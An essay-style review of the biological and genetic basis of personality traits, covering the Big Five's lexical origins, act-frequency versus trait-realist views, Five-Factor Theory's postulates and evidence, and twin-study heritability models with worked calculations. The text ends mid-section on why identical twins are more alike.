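# The biological and genetic basis of personality traits, and whether trait realism depends on it

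## What a personality trait is said to be

A personality trait is either a relatively stable pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour that differs between people, or the inner cause of that pattern. Psychologists disagree about which of the two the word should mean. They agree much more about which traits to measure, and most research now uses the Big Five, which are broad dimensions: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Everyone falls somewhere on each dimension, so an "introvert" is just someone towards the low end of extraversion.

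*Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) reviews research that links most of the Big Five traits to everyday behavior. Students high in extraversion had more conversations than others and spent less time alone. Conscientious students spent more of their time in class. Highly open people kept many different kinds of books in their rooms, and highly neurotic people who fell ill tended to brood over it. Agreeableness is perhaps easiest to see in people low in the trait, who "brag and bully", as McCrae and John write in *An Introduction to the Five-Factor Model and Its Applications*.

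### How the five came out of the dictionary

In 1936 the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed every word in an unabridged English dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. They found almost 18,000, of which about 4,500 named stable traits. Their successors assumed that speakers will eventually have a word for any difference between people that matters in daily life, which psychologists call the lexical hypothesis. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 words down to 35 variables, mainly because factor analysis of a longer list was then too expensive.

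Factor analysis is a method that groups correlated answers. Suppose a thousand people rate themselves on "punctual", "tidy", "talkative" and "sociable". Those who call themselves punctual tend also to call themselves tidy, and talkative people tend to be sociable, but tidiness and talkativeness hardly go together at all. The analyst supposes that a few unobserved quantities lie behind this pattern and writes each answer as a weighted sum of them:

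x = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + λ₅F₅ + e

Here x is a person's answer to one item, on a standard scale. Each F is that person's standing on one factor, each λ, or "loading", is how strongly the item is tied to that factor, and e is everything specific to the item, including error. The factors are latent variables, which researchers don't observe but infer from correlated measurements. If "punctual" loads .7 and "tidy" .6 on the same factor, and neither loads on any other, the model implies a correlation of .7 × .6 = .42 between the two answers. A computer finds the loadings whose implied correlations come closest to the observed ones, and the researcher then names each factor after the items that load on it most heavily. The researcher also chooses how many factors to keep and how to rotate the axes, and the different rotations are mathematically equivalent.

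In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples and found five strong factors and nothing else of consequence. Several later studies borrowed Cattell's variables, however, so the five factors might have resulted from his choice of variables. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1990 with 1,710 adjectives. People rated themselves on all of them, Goldberg scored their answers in 75 groups of related meaning, and the first five factors were the familiar ones. According to John and colleagues, these barely changed when Goldberg switched methods or kept more than five factors. Goldberg had also coined the name "Big Five", to stress how broad the factors are. In his own history, *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, he gives much of the credit for the model's popularity to critics who tried to replace it and failed.

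A second line of work started from questionnaires. Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, wrote scales for neuroticism and extraversion. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae added openness to experience, and by 1985 they also had scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness. When researchers gave the same people both adjective lists and questionnaires, the factors with similar names matched. They also matched when peers did the rating, which is some reason to think the five factors reflect more than how people habitually describe themselves.

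It is less clear how well the Big Five holds across languages. Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, compared dictionary studies in English and twelve other languages. English and German gave the clearest Big Five. Italian and Hungarian studies produced a different set of five factors, and Hebrew and Philippine studies produced seven. A smaller core of sociability, warmth, orderliness and anxiety stayed separate in almost every language.

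A further limit, more important here, is that factor analysis of this kind works on differences between people. McCrae and John use "structure of traits" to mean how traits vary together across individuals, not how anything is organised within one individual. Two people can have the same middling extraversion score even though one is energetic but aloof and the other is lethargic but friendly. So a psychologist can establish that there is a conscientiousness factor in a population without knowing whether any single thing inside a conscientious person corresponds to it.

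### Two readings of "she is conscientious"

Someone who holds the summary view takes "she is conscientious" to sum up how a woman tends to act, think and feel, while a trait realist takes it to name something in her that helps cause her to act that way.

Buss and Craik's *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (1983) gives the fullest statement of the summary view. They propose that "Mary is arrogant" means that, over some period of observation, Mary has performed a high number of arrogant acts compared with the norm. To find out which acts count, they asked undergraduates to think of the three most dominant women or men they knew and to write down five things these people had done that showed their dominance. They did the same for five other traits and drew up a list of 100 acts for each trait. Panels of judges then rated how good an example each act was. They rated forbidding someone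 to leave the room as a central example of dominance and walking ahead of everybody else as a marginal one. Any two judges agreed only weakly about dominance (an average correlation of .20), but the pooled ratings of all 79 were highly reliable (.95), which suggests that people share the category even though its boundaries are unclear.

With such a list, an observer can count the dominant acts of two people over a week. The person with the higher count is more dominant, and the observer may expect the difference to continue, just as an insurer expects more claims from a driver who has already made several. But the count does not identify a cause. Buss and Craik reject statements of the form "she issued the command because she is dominant". They accept that her command had causes, and mention genes, social roles and motives as candidates, but argue that the trait word names none of these.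 Researchers have since largely given up counting acts, as Mõttus, Wood and colleagues (2020) note in *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research*, but one can still accept Buss and Craik's view of what trait words mean without using their method.

Goldberg and Gerard Saucier are more reserved. *The Language of Personality* (Saucier and Goldberg, 1996) borrows a distinction from biology between phenotypes, meaning observable characteristics, and genotypes, meaning their underlying causes. Ordinary observers cannot see the causes, so ordinary personality words must refer to the observable characteristics, which might come from genes, upbringing or both. Saucier and Goldberg reject the label "trait theory" for their work because they don't assume that these characteristics are stable or have any particular origin. They prefer "attribute", since "trait" suggests something lasting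 and perhaps something inner. They are agnostic on these questions, and a trait realist could accept all their findings. They even accept a "moderate" realism about words, holding that when a language has many closely related terms for a quality, those terms very probably refer to something real.

Allport was a realist in the stronger sense. He held that a trait is a "bona fide mental structure" that explains behaviour, and Eysenck treated traits as biological mechanisms. McCrae and Costa (1995), in *Trait explanations in personality psychology*, describe traits as basic dispositions which, together with outside influences such as a culture's shared meanings, help to cause a person's habits, attitudes and skills. In their Five-Factor Theory, these dispositions are "basic tendencies" that come from biology. John and colleagues give the example "Paul likes to go to parties because he is extraverted",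 which is circular if "extraverted" only describes what Paul typically does. McCrae and Costa avoid the circularity by letting the word stand in for biological structures and processes that nobody has yet identified.

McCrae and John also call traits real entities, and they offer evidence that raters do not merely project them onto other people. For example, the five factors predict divorce and performance at work, and it is hard to see how a fiction in the rater's mind could do that. This is a good argument against projection but a much weaker one against Buss and Craik, who would expect a record of past conduct to predict later conduct whatever the causes were. The evidence that traits are more than an illusion therefore does not establish that they are inner causes.

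### What the fragility of glass has to do with it

Both camps use the word "disposition", which covers several different claims. Buss and Craik explain the differences by comparing a dominant person with a brittle glass.

A disposition is a property defined by what its bearer would do under given conditions. Fragile things break when struck, and a glass that sits untouched in a cupboard for a century is fragile all that time. Buss and Craik's description of Mary is different because they follow the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who thought that nobody can rightly be called "generous" without actual incidents over time. On that account, a trait word is a summary of what a person has done. A disposition in the full sense also includes what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

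The underlying basis of a disposition is the structure that makes it hold. The basis of glass's fragility, for example, is the way its molecules bond. A mechanism is a set of organised parts and operations that produces a pattern of behaviour. When glass breaks, a blow stresses it, the stress concentrates at the tip of a tiny flaw, the bonds there give way, and the crack moves on to the next bonds. Describing this mechanism is more informative than saying only what kind of bonds the glass has.

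Philosophers disagree about how a disposition relates to its basis. David Armstrong and Robert Cummins hold that the two are identical, so brittleness is a kind of molecular bonding and can cause a glass to shatter. Brian O'Shaughnessy denies that dispositions play any causal role. Buss and Craik agree with O'Shaughnessy, but one can compare traits to the brittleness of glass without accepting his view.

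The same distinctions apply to the conscientious woman. The claim that she would keep her appointments in a new job or a foreign city goes beyond a report that she has kept them so far. A further claim is that some structure in her makes this so, and a still further one is that the structure has parts that work together in a way someone could describe. People knew that glass was fragile, and could suppose that something in the glass made it so, centuries before they had any theory of molecular bonds. A trait realist may likewise believe that something in the woman keeps her punctual without knowing how it works.

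### Describing, predicting and explaining

Psychologists often treat a trait that predicts behaviour well as one that explains it. Mõttus and colleagues argue that description, prediction and explanation are separate aims, and that what serves one may serve another poorly. Their main example is the relation between personality and age.

Describing an age difference in a trait means saying how older and younger people's answers differ, and it helps to compare their answers to individual questions. Within a single assertiveness scale, older people took charge more readily than younger people but were less inclined to get others to do things. The total score alone would not show this.

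Prediction here means estimating the ages of people whose data were not used to build the model. Ages predicted from Big Five scores alone correlated with real ages at .28. The correlation was .44 using 30 narrower traits, .54 using 120 single questionnaire items, and .65 using 300 items. Shared variance therefore rose from about 8 per cent to about 42 per cent. The information was spread thinly over many items, since the correlation was still .41 without the most predictive half of them. Yet nobody thinks that a person's answers explain their age. The 300-item model, which predicts best, is also nearly useless as a description because no reader can take in 300 small coefficients at once.

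An explanation in the strict sense has to identify causes. If X caused Y, Y would not have happened as it did without X, and the best test is to change X and see whether Y changes. By this standard, Mõttus and colleagues find little evidence that the Big Five are good units for explaining behaviour. One reason is that the same score can arise in many ways. They simulated an artificially simple trait with only five ingredients, each low, medium or high, and selected the cases whose total fell almost exactly in the middle. Hundreds of different combinations had produced that total, and only 7 per cent of the cases were medium on all five ingredients. Asendorpf (2016) goes further in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, concluding that broad traits are useful for description and prediction but do not explain how personality develops or what effects it has.

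A realist can reply that each person's score still has some source, even if it is not the same one in everybody. That is fair, but it concedes a lot, because "conscientiousness" would then no longer name one kind of inner cause that all conscientious people share.

John and colleagues regard "what is a trait?" as fundamentally an empirical question. Part of it is, since research can discover whether conscientious people share some inner structure, but no experiment will decide whether calling someone conscientious commits the speaker to the existence of such a structure. If realism about human traits requires a mechanism behind the behaviour, known or unknown, then judging an AI model's character only by how the model would behave across situations may leave out part of what character is.

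## Five-Factor Theory: traits as inborn basic tendencies

McCrae and Costa's Five-Factor Theory describes what extraverted or conscientious people have inside them and how it affects what they do. Psychologists such as Goldberg use the five factors without accepting the theory. McCrae and Costa developed it in the early 1990s, mainly to explain why traits are so stable. Adults marry, divorce, change careers, fall ill and live through wars, yet their trait scores seemed to change very little. Researchers studying twins were also attributing about half of the variation in those scores to genetic differences. McCrae and Costa concluded that traits must be a different kind of thing from habits and beliefs, which people learn and which clearly do change with experience.

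### The parts of the system

McCrae and Costa describe personality as a system of components and specify which can act on which. A basic tendency is a psychological potential that comes from biology, such as a need for variety or a proneness to sadness. A characteristic adaptation is a habit, skill, attitude, role or goal that a person develops as basic tendencies meet an environment. McCrae and Costa (2008), in *Empirical and Theoretical Status of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, give the example of a man who speaks Hindi because he was born with the human capacity for speech and grew up in India. Likewise, a woman may smile at strangers because she was born agreeable and grew up in America, where people find this appropriate.

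| Component | What it includes | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological bases | Genes, brain structures | Disease, injury, drugs |
| Basic tendencies | The Big Five traits, intelligence, musical ability | Biological bases only |
| Characteristic adaptations | Habits, attitudes, skills, roles | Basic tendencies and external influences |
| Self-concept (one of the adaptations) | A person's view of herself | Her traits, and what she sees herself do |
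| External influences | Cultural norms, the immediate situation | Partly the person, who chooses and changes her surroundings |
| Objective biography | Everything a person does and experiences | Characteristic adaptations and the situation |

Five-Factor Theory includes no causal path from external influences or behaviour to basic tendencies. On this view, a harsh boss may change a woman's beliefs, working habits and view of herself, but not how neurotic she is.

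Over years, basic tendencies and surroundings together produce adaptations. At any given moment, the situation calls up several of these adaptations, which together produce behaviour. McCrae and Costa therefore don't expect any one trait to predict single acts well. They give the example of Admiral Nelson, who spent many months defending the corrupt court of Naples against a democratic uprising. Nelson was exceptionally dutiful, but he also had his own ideas about where his duty lay, and he was vain enough to enjoy the court's flattery. His affair with the English ambassador's wife may have mattered too.

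People low in openness, whom McCrae and Costa call "closed", illustrate the whole system. Their basic tendency is to have little need for change or uncertainty, which presumably comes from something in their genes and brains. They come to prefer a simple, familiar world, and they learn over the years that tradition and stereotypes supply answers that take little thought. Many acquire what the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster call a need for closure, a tendency to "seize" the first credible answer and then "freeze" on it. McCrae and Costa count this as a characteristic adaptation because it takes experience to develop. The basic tendency also shapes the self-concept, as closed people start to think of themselves as conservative and down-to-earth. They look for friends and spouses who will not challenge their beliefs, and these companions make the habits easier to keep. When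 a closed man dismisses a new idea over dinner, that act becomes part of his objective biography.

A different upbringing would have given the same man different opinions, but on McCrae and Costa's account it would not have made him any more open. If he had grown up in a commune, he might have clung to its conventions instead.

### Why a trait is not a pattern of behaviour

McCrae and Costa place traits only among the basic tendencies. A trait is therefore neither a pattern of behaviour, as Buss and Craik had proposed, nor one of the plans, skills or desires that lead to such a pattern. Nobody can observe a trait directly, even in themselves. A woman who calls herself anxious has inferred this from how she has felt and acted, much as her friends would, although she has more evidence.

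Their main reason is that characteristic adaptations differ enormously between cultures, families and stages of life, while traits seem not to. For example, they describe Saudi Arabia as a country where women do not speak to men outside their close family, and suggest that an extraverted Saudi woman will be especially talkative among her female friends, whereas an extraverted American woman may chat to anyone. These two women would seem to have different traits if extraversion were simply a pattern of behaviour, but they can have the same trait if it is a tendency that each expresses as her culture allows. McCrae and Costa add that the stability of traits, and the appearance of the same five factors in many cultures, make sense only if the environment has no direct effect on traits.

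That last step is too strong. A trait could be an inner cause of behaviour and still respond to experience, as a muscle does to exercise. McCrae and Costa claim both that traits are inner causes and that experience doesn't affect them, but either claim could be true without the other. Evidence that ordinary experience changes people's traits would count against Five-Factor Theory, but a trait realist could accept it.

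### Origin, development and structure

The theory has sixteen postulates, and most are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that people have a self-concept. The dispute is mainly about these three:

- Postulate 1b, on origin: traits are "endogenous basic tendencies", which means that they arise from within the organism. Outside events can alter them by affecting their biological bases.
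- Postulate 1c, on development: traits develop through "intrinsic maturation", which happens mostly in the first third of life but never quite stops. Other biological processes that change the basis of a trait can also play a part.
- Postulate 1d, on structure: traits form a hierarchy that runs from narrow ones to broad ones, and the Big Five are at the top.

The original version of postulate 1c was that traits reach a mature form in adulthood and "thereafter they are stable". Later longitudinal studies found small average changes in all five traits after age 30. A 30-year-old extravert is still likely to be an extravert at 70, but a less active one. McCrae and Costa reworded the postulate and explained that they had never thought traits were immutable. Their main claim is that biological maturation, not life experience, determines the course of any change.

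Postulate 1d doesn't explain why there are five factors. McCrae and John had compared the number to the eight American presidents who came from Virginia, a fact no theory predicts. The postulate would be false if someone found another factor as broad as the five, or a real factor above them. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee have proposed honesty-humility as a sixth, but McCrae and Costa reply that honesty and modesty already belong to agreeableness.

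In 1997, John Digman argued for broader factors after finding that agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tended to go together, as did extraversion and openness. The traits in each group may share a biological cause. But the same correlations could also arise if some people describe themselves too favorably on several traits at once. McCrae and Costa tested the two explanations using self-ratings and observer ratings of 532 adults. A real broad factor should appear in both sets of ratings. The factor that combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism appeared only in the observer ratings, and the other appeared mainly there. When McCrae and Costa instead allowed for separate biases in self-ratings and observer ratings, all five original factors appeared clearly.

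Postulate 1d passes that test, but not every result fits it. In an earlier study, McCrae and Costa found a correlation of .25 between people's own ratings of their openness and their peers' ratings of their extraversion. A bias in how people describe themselves can't easily explain that correlation. McCrae and Costa suggest that the peers may share a stereotype of extraverts as open people, and they accept that the broad factors may be partly real.

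### The same structure everywhere?

Allik, Realo and McCrae recall that studies of how culture shapes personality were central to social science in the early twentieth century. As late as 1996, a reviewer of McCrae and Costa's main questionnaire, the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, expected other cultures to produce other factors and saw little chance of finding five. McCrae and Costa reasoned instead that if traits depend only on biology, and all human beings share a genome, personality should have the same structure everywhere.

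For *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005), college students in 50 cultures rated 11,985 people on the questionnaire, each student choosing someone they knew well. The American five-factor structure appeared clearly in most of the cultures and recognisably in all of them.

McCrae and Costa call this kind of result "powerful evidence" for their theory. It does count against the view that each culture creates its own dimensions of personality, but a questionnaire written to measure five factors is not well suited to finding a sixth. Saucier and Goldberg found that dictionary studies, which begin with each language's own words, recover the Big Five less consistently. McCrae and Costa reply that a fair comparison needs the same questions in every culture, and that dictionary studies are only indirectly about personality. Some languages have no colour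 words except "dark" and "light", yet their speakers are not colour-blind. The reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the original case for the five factors, which came from an English dictionary.

*Mapping Chinese personality* (Yik, 2023) reviews studies that used translated versions of the NEO inventory in Chinese communities. The five-factor structure appeared in some samples but not in others, although people's scores on all five traits were consistent when they retook the test.

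The argument from a shared genome also has a gap. The five factors describe how people differ, and genes that everyone shares cannot by themselves explain differences. People everywhere also grow up among adults, compete with rivals and have to make a living, and these shared conditions might help produce a common structure. The 50-culture study therefore supports a universal structure much better than it supports a purely biological origin.

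In its results, women scored a little higher than men on neuroticism and agreeableness, as in earlier findings, but the differences were largest in Western cultures. A simple theory of social roles would predict larger differences in traditional societies, and a purely biological theory gives no obvious reason for their size to vary. McCrae and Costa suspect that the pattern is an artefact, since women in traditional cultures may compare themselves only with other women.

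### Maturation or social roles

On average, people become less neurotic, extraverted and open between adolescence and old age, and more agreeable and conscientious. Postulate 1c implies that this pattern should be much the same everywhere. McCrae, Costa and their colleagues examined it in 5,085 people aged 14 and over in Germany, Britain, Spain, the Czech Republic and Turkey. In all five countries, adolescents were less conscientious than middle-aged and older adults. Another study compared Chinese people, many of whom had lived through the Cultural Revolution, with Americans born in the same years, and found very similar age differences. In the 50-culture study, however, age differences followed this pattern for only three of the five factors.

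All of these studies compared people of different ages at a single time, so the older people might have differed from the younger ones because of when they grew up. Similar results in China and America make this less likely, since the two countries had different histories. But comparing countries cannot separate the effects of biological maturation from those of experiences that nearly all adults have.

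Social investment theory, which Brent Roberts and colleagues proposed in 2005, attributes the changes to such experiences. McCrae and Costa discuss it as a rival to their own account. Adults everywhere have to find partners, bring up children and hold down work, and agreeableness and conscientiousness help with all of this. Extraversion and openness matter less once a person has found a place in the adult world. Societies therefore encourage the more useful traits, and people change as they commit themselves to adult roles. The theory attributes the change to commitment rather than to occupying the role, so Roberts and colleagues can accept a finding that parents did not become more conscientious than people who stayed childless. McCrae and Costa comment that one might have expected parents to be more committed to parenthood, on average, than other people.

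McCrae and Costa agree that these changes are useful and that societies reward them, but deny that the rewards cause them. They suggest that the changes evolved, because people whose agreeableness and conscientiousness rose after adolescence may have raised more children successfully and passed on a tendency to mature this way.

Both theories predict similar age trends across cultures, so finding such trends does little to decide between them. As a better test, McCrae and Costa propose following people over many years in countries where adult responsibilities start early. If people there mature earlier, that would favour social investment theory, and if they mature on the usual schedule, that would favour Five-Factor Theory. In 2008 McCrae and Costa knew of no long-term studies of personality outside the West.

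### Stability, parents and chimpanzees

Average levels of a trait can change while people keep their places relative to one another. Someone who is more open to experience than her contemporaries at 30 will probably still be so at 80, even though the whole group has become less open. In 1992 McCrae and Costa estimated that about three-fifths of the variance in traits was stable across adulthood. They later raised this to perhaps four-fifths, based on studies lasting more than 40 years and after allowing for measurement error. One would expect this stability if traits have a lasting biological basis, but also if people's circumstances stayed much the same, and McCrae and Costa themselves think that people choose surroundings that suit their traits.

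McCrae and Costa also point out that decades of research on child-rearing have found hardly any lasting effect of parents on their children's traits, except perhaps in extreme cases. Twin and adoption studies also find that growing up in the same home does little to make people alike. Many psychologists had expected otherwise, so this is a success for the theory. These findings are weaker evidence about the effects of friends and jobs, which can differ between children in one family, and of a whole culture, which every family in a study may share. McCrae and Costa concede that support for their "radical position" comes mostly from a lack of good evidence for environmental effects.

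Studies of chimpanzees in zoos and an African sanctuary have found something like the five factors. McCrae and Costa infer that forerunners of these traits may have evolved in common ancestors of some or all primates. The finding makes it hard to regard the five factors as a product of human culture alone. But human observers rate the chimpanzees, so some of the structure may come from how people think about personality.

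### The evidence from Canada

McCrae and Costa list several findings that seem to contradict postulate 1b. In one study, people who did hazardous or physically demanding work became less trusting over ten years. Other studies linked personality change to young adults' jobs or to divorce. Successive generations of American college students differed considerably in extraversion.

McCrae and Costa find most of this unconvincing. One study found that divorced women became less dominant, but another found that they became more extraverted, even though dominance is part of extraversion. The study of young adults could not establish whether their personalities had changed before or after their experiences at work. A 15-year study of nearly 2,000 adults did not reproduce the generational differences. Nearly all the studies also relied on self-reports, so perhaps only people's self-concepts had changed.

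The evidence that most challenges Five-Factor Theory comes from one of its proponents. In 1998 McCrae, with Yik and three others, reported three studies of Chinese students. The first, of 162 bilingual students in Hong Kong, showed that translation alone did not explain earlier differences between Chinese and North American scores. The second compared 633 undergraduates of Chinese and European ancestry in Canada. Recent Chinese immigrants had profiles much like those of students in Hong Kong, but ethnic Chinese students born in Canada were closer to European Canadians, especially in openness and agreeableness. In the third, peer ratings of 99 Chinese students supported most of the results.

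The students were not randomly assigned to grow up in Canada, and families who emigrated a generation earlier may have differed from recent arrivals. But the study compared people of similar ancestry, and the peer ratings make it unlikely that the students had merely learned to describe themselves differently. The researchers attributed some of the other differences, in feelings of competence and vulnerability to stress, to different cultural standards for judging these traits, but they thought exposure to Canadian culture had actually increased openness. McCrae and Costa call this important evidence against Five-Factor Theory, and accept that they would have to modify the theory if others replicated the finding.

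### Can anything refute the postulate on origin?

McCrae and Costa did revise postulate 1b, but for a different reason. In the nineteenth century an explosion drove a metal rod through the brain of an American railroad worker, Phineas Gage, and his personality changed dramatically. Drugs that act on the brain can also alter traits, and so can psychotherapy. McCrae and Costa explain the effect of psychotherapy by noting that it can cure depression, which is a brain disease. The revised postulate allows for these cases by stating that the environment can change the biological bases of a trait, which in turn change the trait.

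The size of this concession depends on what counts as changing the biological bases. Psychotherapy is largely conversation, and presumably every lasting change in a person involves some change in the brain. If talking to a therapist can alter a trait by changing the brain, so can a divorce or a childhood in Vancouver. If all such changes count as biological, no effect of experience could contradict the postulate.

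McCrae and Costa do not read the postulate that loosely. In 2008 they still held that neither culture nor life experience affects traits, and their examples of biological influences were things like disease, malnutrition and hormones in the womb. They also treated the Canadian result as a threat, though they could have explained it away as an effect on the brain. So the postulate, as they use it, can be refuted. But they give no rule for deciding in advance which experiences work through biology in the relevant sense, and psychotherapy shows why they need one.

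Another difficulty is that nobody observes basic tendencies directly. Questionnaires ask about habits, preferences and feelings, so when someone's answers change, a defender of the theory can always reply that only the person's adaptations have changed. Ratings by friends help rule out a mere change of self-concept, but friends see only behaviour. Experiments do not easily solve the problem. *A Framework for Causality in Personality* includes the objection that, within this kind of theory, it is hard even to describe a situation in which an unconscientious person would become conscientious, let alone to create one in an experiment.

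An independent measure of the biological bases would help with both problems, because researchers could then check whether an experience had altered those bases, but nobody has one. Mõttus and colleagues point out that few known genetic variants or brain systems contribute to only one broad trait. McCrae and Costa would welcome biological explanations but think that detailed theories may be premature. They cite the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger, whose theory of personality and brain chemistry relied heavily on early genetic findings that later studies failed to replicate. Their own theory includes genes and brain structures, but they acknowledge that the precise mechanisms by which these produce traits "are not yet specified".

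## What twin and family studies measure

Twin studies allowed McCrae and Costa to argue that traits are inborn without knowing which genes or brain systems produce them. Psychologists first studied twins in the 1920s, using the new intelligence tests. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (Plomin, 2023) describes a 1976 study by John Loehlin and Robert Nichols of personality in 850 pairs of twins. Genes seemed to matter about equally for every trait, and growing up in the same home hardly made twins more alike, two results that have held up since.

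Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers measure the differences as variance, the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. In the simplest model, the variance is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part. Questionnaire scores give only the total variance, so researchers estimate each part by comparing relatives whose genetic similarity they know.

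### Two kinds of twins

Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg and have nearly the same DNA. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people, as ordinary siblings do. Both kinds of twins usually grow up with the same parents at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in extraversion than fraternal twins, their greater genetic similarity is the obvious explanation.

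A researcher gives a questionnaire to a few hundred pairs of each kind and calculates how strongly the twins' scores correlate. The usual model divides the variance into parts that add up to 1:

- A, additive genetic effects: each DNA variant raises or lowers the trait by some amount, whatever other variants the person has.
- D, non-additive genetic effects: what a variant does depends on the person's other copy of the same gene (dominance) or on other genes (epistasis).
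- C, shared environment: anything other than genes that makes twins alike because they grew up together, such as their parents' income.
- E, the remainder: anything that makes even identical twins in one home differ, including separate friends, illnesses, chance events in development and errors of measurement.

Additive effects run reliably in families because parents pass on single genes, not combinations of them. Animal breeders depend on this. In the late 1950s P. L. Broadhurst, a psychologist at the University of London, began breeding rats for how much they defecated in a brightly lit arena, which he took as a sign of emotionality. The high and low lines differed clearly within a few generations, as Blizard, Adams and Boomsma (2023) recount in *The genetics of neuroticism*.

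The expected correlations for twins who grow up together are:

r(identical) = A + D + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + ¼D + C

Identical twins share every genetic effect. Fraternal twins share half of A but only a quarter of D, because a dominance effect depends on both copies of a gene. Fraternal twins have a one in two chance of receiving the same copy from their mother and a one in two chance from their father, so they match on both a quarter of the time. E appears in neither equation because it makes twins differ.

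### A worked example

Suppose that identical twins correlate at .46 on some trait and fraternal twins at .20. The quickest way to analyse these numbers is a formula named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer, which leaves out D. The gap between the two correlations is then half of A, so doubling it gives the heritability:

A = 2 × (.46 − .20) = .52

The shared environment is whatever remains of the identical twins' correlation:

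C = 2 × .20 − .46 = −.06

A share of the variance cannot be negative. The heritability of .52 cannot be right either, because identical twins correlate at only .46 despite sharing all their genes and a home.

Chance can produce a small negative value. These correlations are invented, but *Heritability of Personality* (Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić, 2017) lists a Dutch sample of 1,528 identical and 1,277 fraternal pairs with the same correlations. Given their standard errors, −.06 would be only about one standard error below zero. But most of the samples in the paper's list also give a negative value, which suggests that the formula leaves something out.

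The usual remedy is to assume that C is zero and to put D back:

A + D = .46

½A + ¼D = .20

Multiplying the second equation by four gives 2A + D = .80. Subtracting the first equation from this gives A = .34, so D = .12 and E = 1 − .46 = .54. Geneticists call A the narrow-sense heritability, here 34 per cent, and A + D the broad-sense heritability, here 46 per cent.

This solution depends on the assumption about C, because two correlations cannot determine A, C and D at once. If C were .05, the same correlations would give A = .19 and D = .22. As Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015) explain in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, researchers normally include C in the model if the fraternal correlation is more than half the identical one, and D if it is less.

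Even with C fixed at zero, the estimate of broad-sense heritability (A + D) is much more precise than the separate estimates of A and D. In the Dutch sample, the standard error would be .02 for broad-sense heritability but about .12 for D, as large as the estimate of D itself. Separating A from D therefore takes many thousands of twins.

### What the large analyses found

Vukasović and Bratko's *Heritability of personality* (2015) combined 62 independent estimates based on self-ratings by more than 100,000 people. The average heritability was 40 per cent, but it differed by type of study. Twin studies gave 47 per cent, and family and adoption studies 22 per cent. Heritability did not vary significantly with gender or with the model of personality used.

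In a family study, researchers typically double the correlation between parents and children, since a parent passes on half of their genes. If the children live with their parents, the result may also include effects of upbringing. An adoption study can avoid this by comparing adopted children with their biological parents, who share genes with them but not a home. But adoption studies of personality are rare, and Bratko and colleagues list only one.

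They also pooled the correlations themselves from the same body of research. The table compares these with the values expected if all genetic effects were additive, and if some were not. Both sets of expected values come from the twin equations, with C set to zero and D treated as pure dominance, which adds nothing to the resemblance between parent and child.

| Pair | Pooled correlation | Expected if A = .47 | Expected if A = .33, D = .14 |
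|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | .47 | .47 | .47 |
| Identical twins raised apart | .45 | .47 | .47 |
| Fraternal twins raised together | .20 | .24 | .20 |
| Fraternal twins raised apart | .16 | .24 | .20 |
| Mother and child | .14 | .24 | .17 |
| Father and child | .13 | .24 | .17 |

The last column has to match the correlations for twins raised together, since A and D come from those correlations. But it also comes fairly close to the other four rows, which were not used in the calculation. Non-additive effects, which make twins alike without making children like their parents, would therefore explain most of the gap between twin and family studies.

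*Harmonization of Neuroticism and Extraversion phenotypes across inventories and cohorts* (van den Berg, de Moor and colleagues, 2014) is the largest test of this idea for single traits. It used six groups of twins from Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia. Even within one group, people had often answered different questionnaires, so the researchers used those who had completed several to put all the scores on a common scale. The neuroticism data covered 29,496 pairs, some with a score for only one twin. The broad-sense heritability of neuroticism was 48 per cent, of which 27 percentage points were additive and 21 non-additive. For extraversion it was 49 per cent, split almost equally. Leaving out the non-additive part made the model fit much worse for both traits.

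The results for single countries are less consistent. The Swedish correlations for extraversion were .52 and .26, which imply no non-additive effects. The Finnish ones were .48 and .14, and the same equations then give D = .40 and A = .08. Both samples included thousands of pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. It also seems unlikely that genes combine so differently in two neighbouring countries. Perhaps the questionnaires, or the way twins answer them, account for part of the difference. Van den Berg and colleagues warn that skewed scales may have inflated D, though they think D is too large for skew to explain all of it.

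Polderman and colleagues covered nearly every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. These studies reported on 17,804 traits, including weight, height, eye conditions and social values as well as personality. The average reported heritability was 49 per cent, and the shared environment accounted for another 17 per cent. The heritability figure is very close to the one for personality, but an average over so many unrelated traits is a poor guide to any one of them. The comparison is more informative about D. In 69 per cent of studies, the identical correlation was consistent with being exactly twice the fraternal one, as one would expect if all genetic effects were additive and the shared environment had no effect. Personality is therefore somewhat unusual, because explaining it apparently requires non-additive effects.

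The 49 per cent figure is probably a little low. Falconer's formula, applied to the average correlations of .64 and .34, gives 60 per cent. Polderman and colleagues trace much of the discrepancy to researchers choosing a model separately for each study. Researchers report C when it comes out above zero by chance but drop it when it comes out below zero. Over many studies, this makes C look too large and heritability too small.

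*Personality Genomics*, a newer review by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), puts the heritability of personality traits at 30 to 60 per cent and finds that shared environment typically has no effect. The genetic differences that studies measure directly from DNA account for much less of the variance.

Most of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. Only 5 per cent of the studies that Polderman and colleagues found were from Asia, and fewer than 1 per cent were from Africa and South America combined. A South Korean sample listed by Bratko and colleagues had correlations of .42 and .17, similar to those elsewhere, but one sample is weak evidence.

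### Why identical twins are so much more alike

Bratko and colleagues consider non-additive effects the most important explanation for the gap between twin and family studies, though not the only possible one. Blizard and colleagues also favour this explanation.

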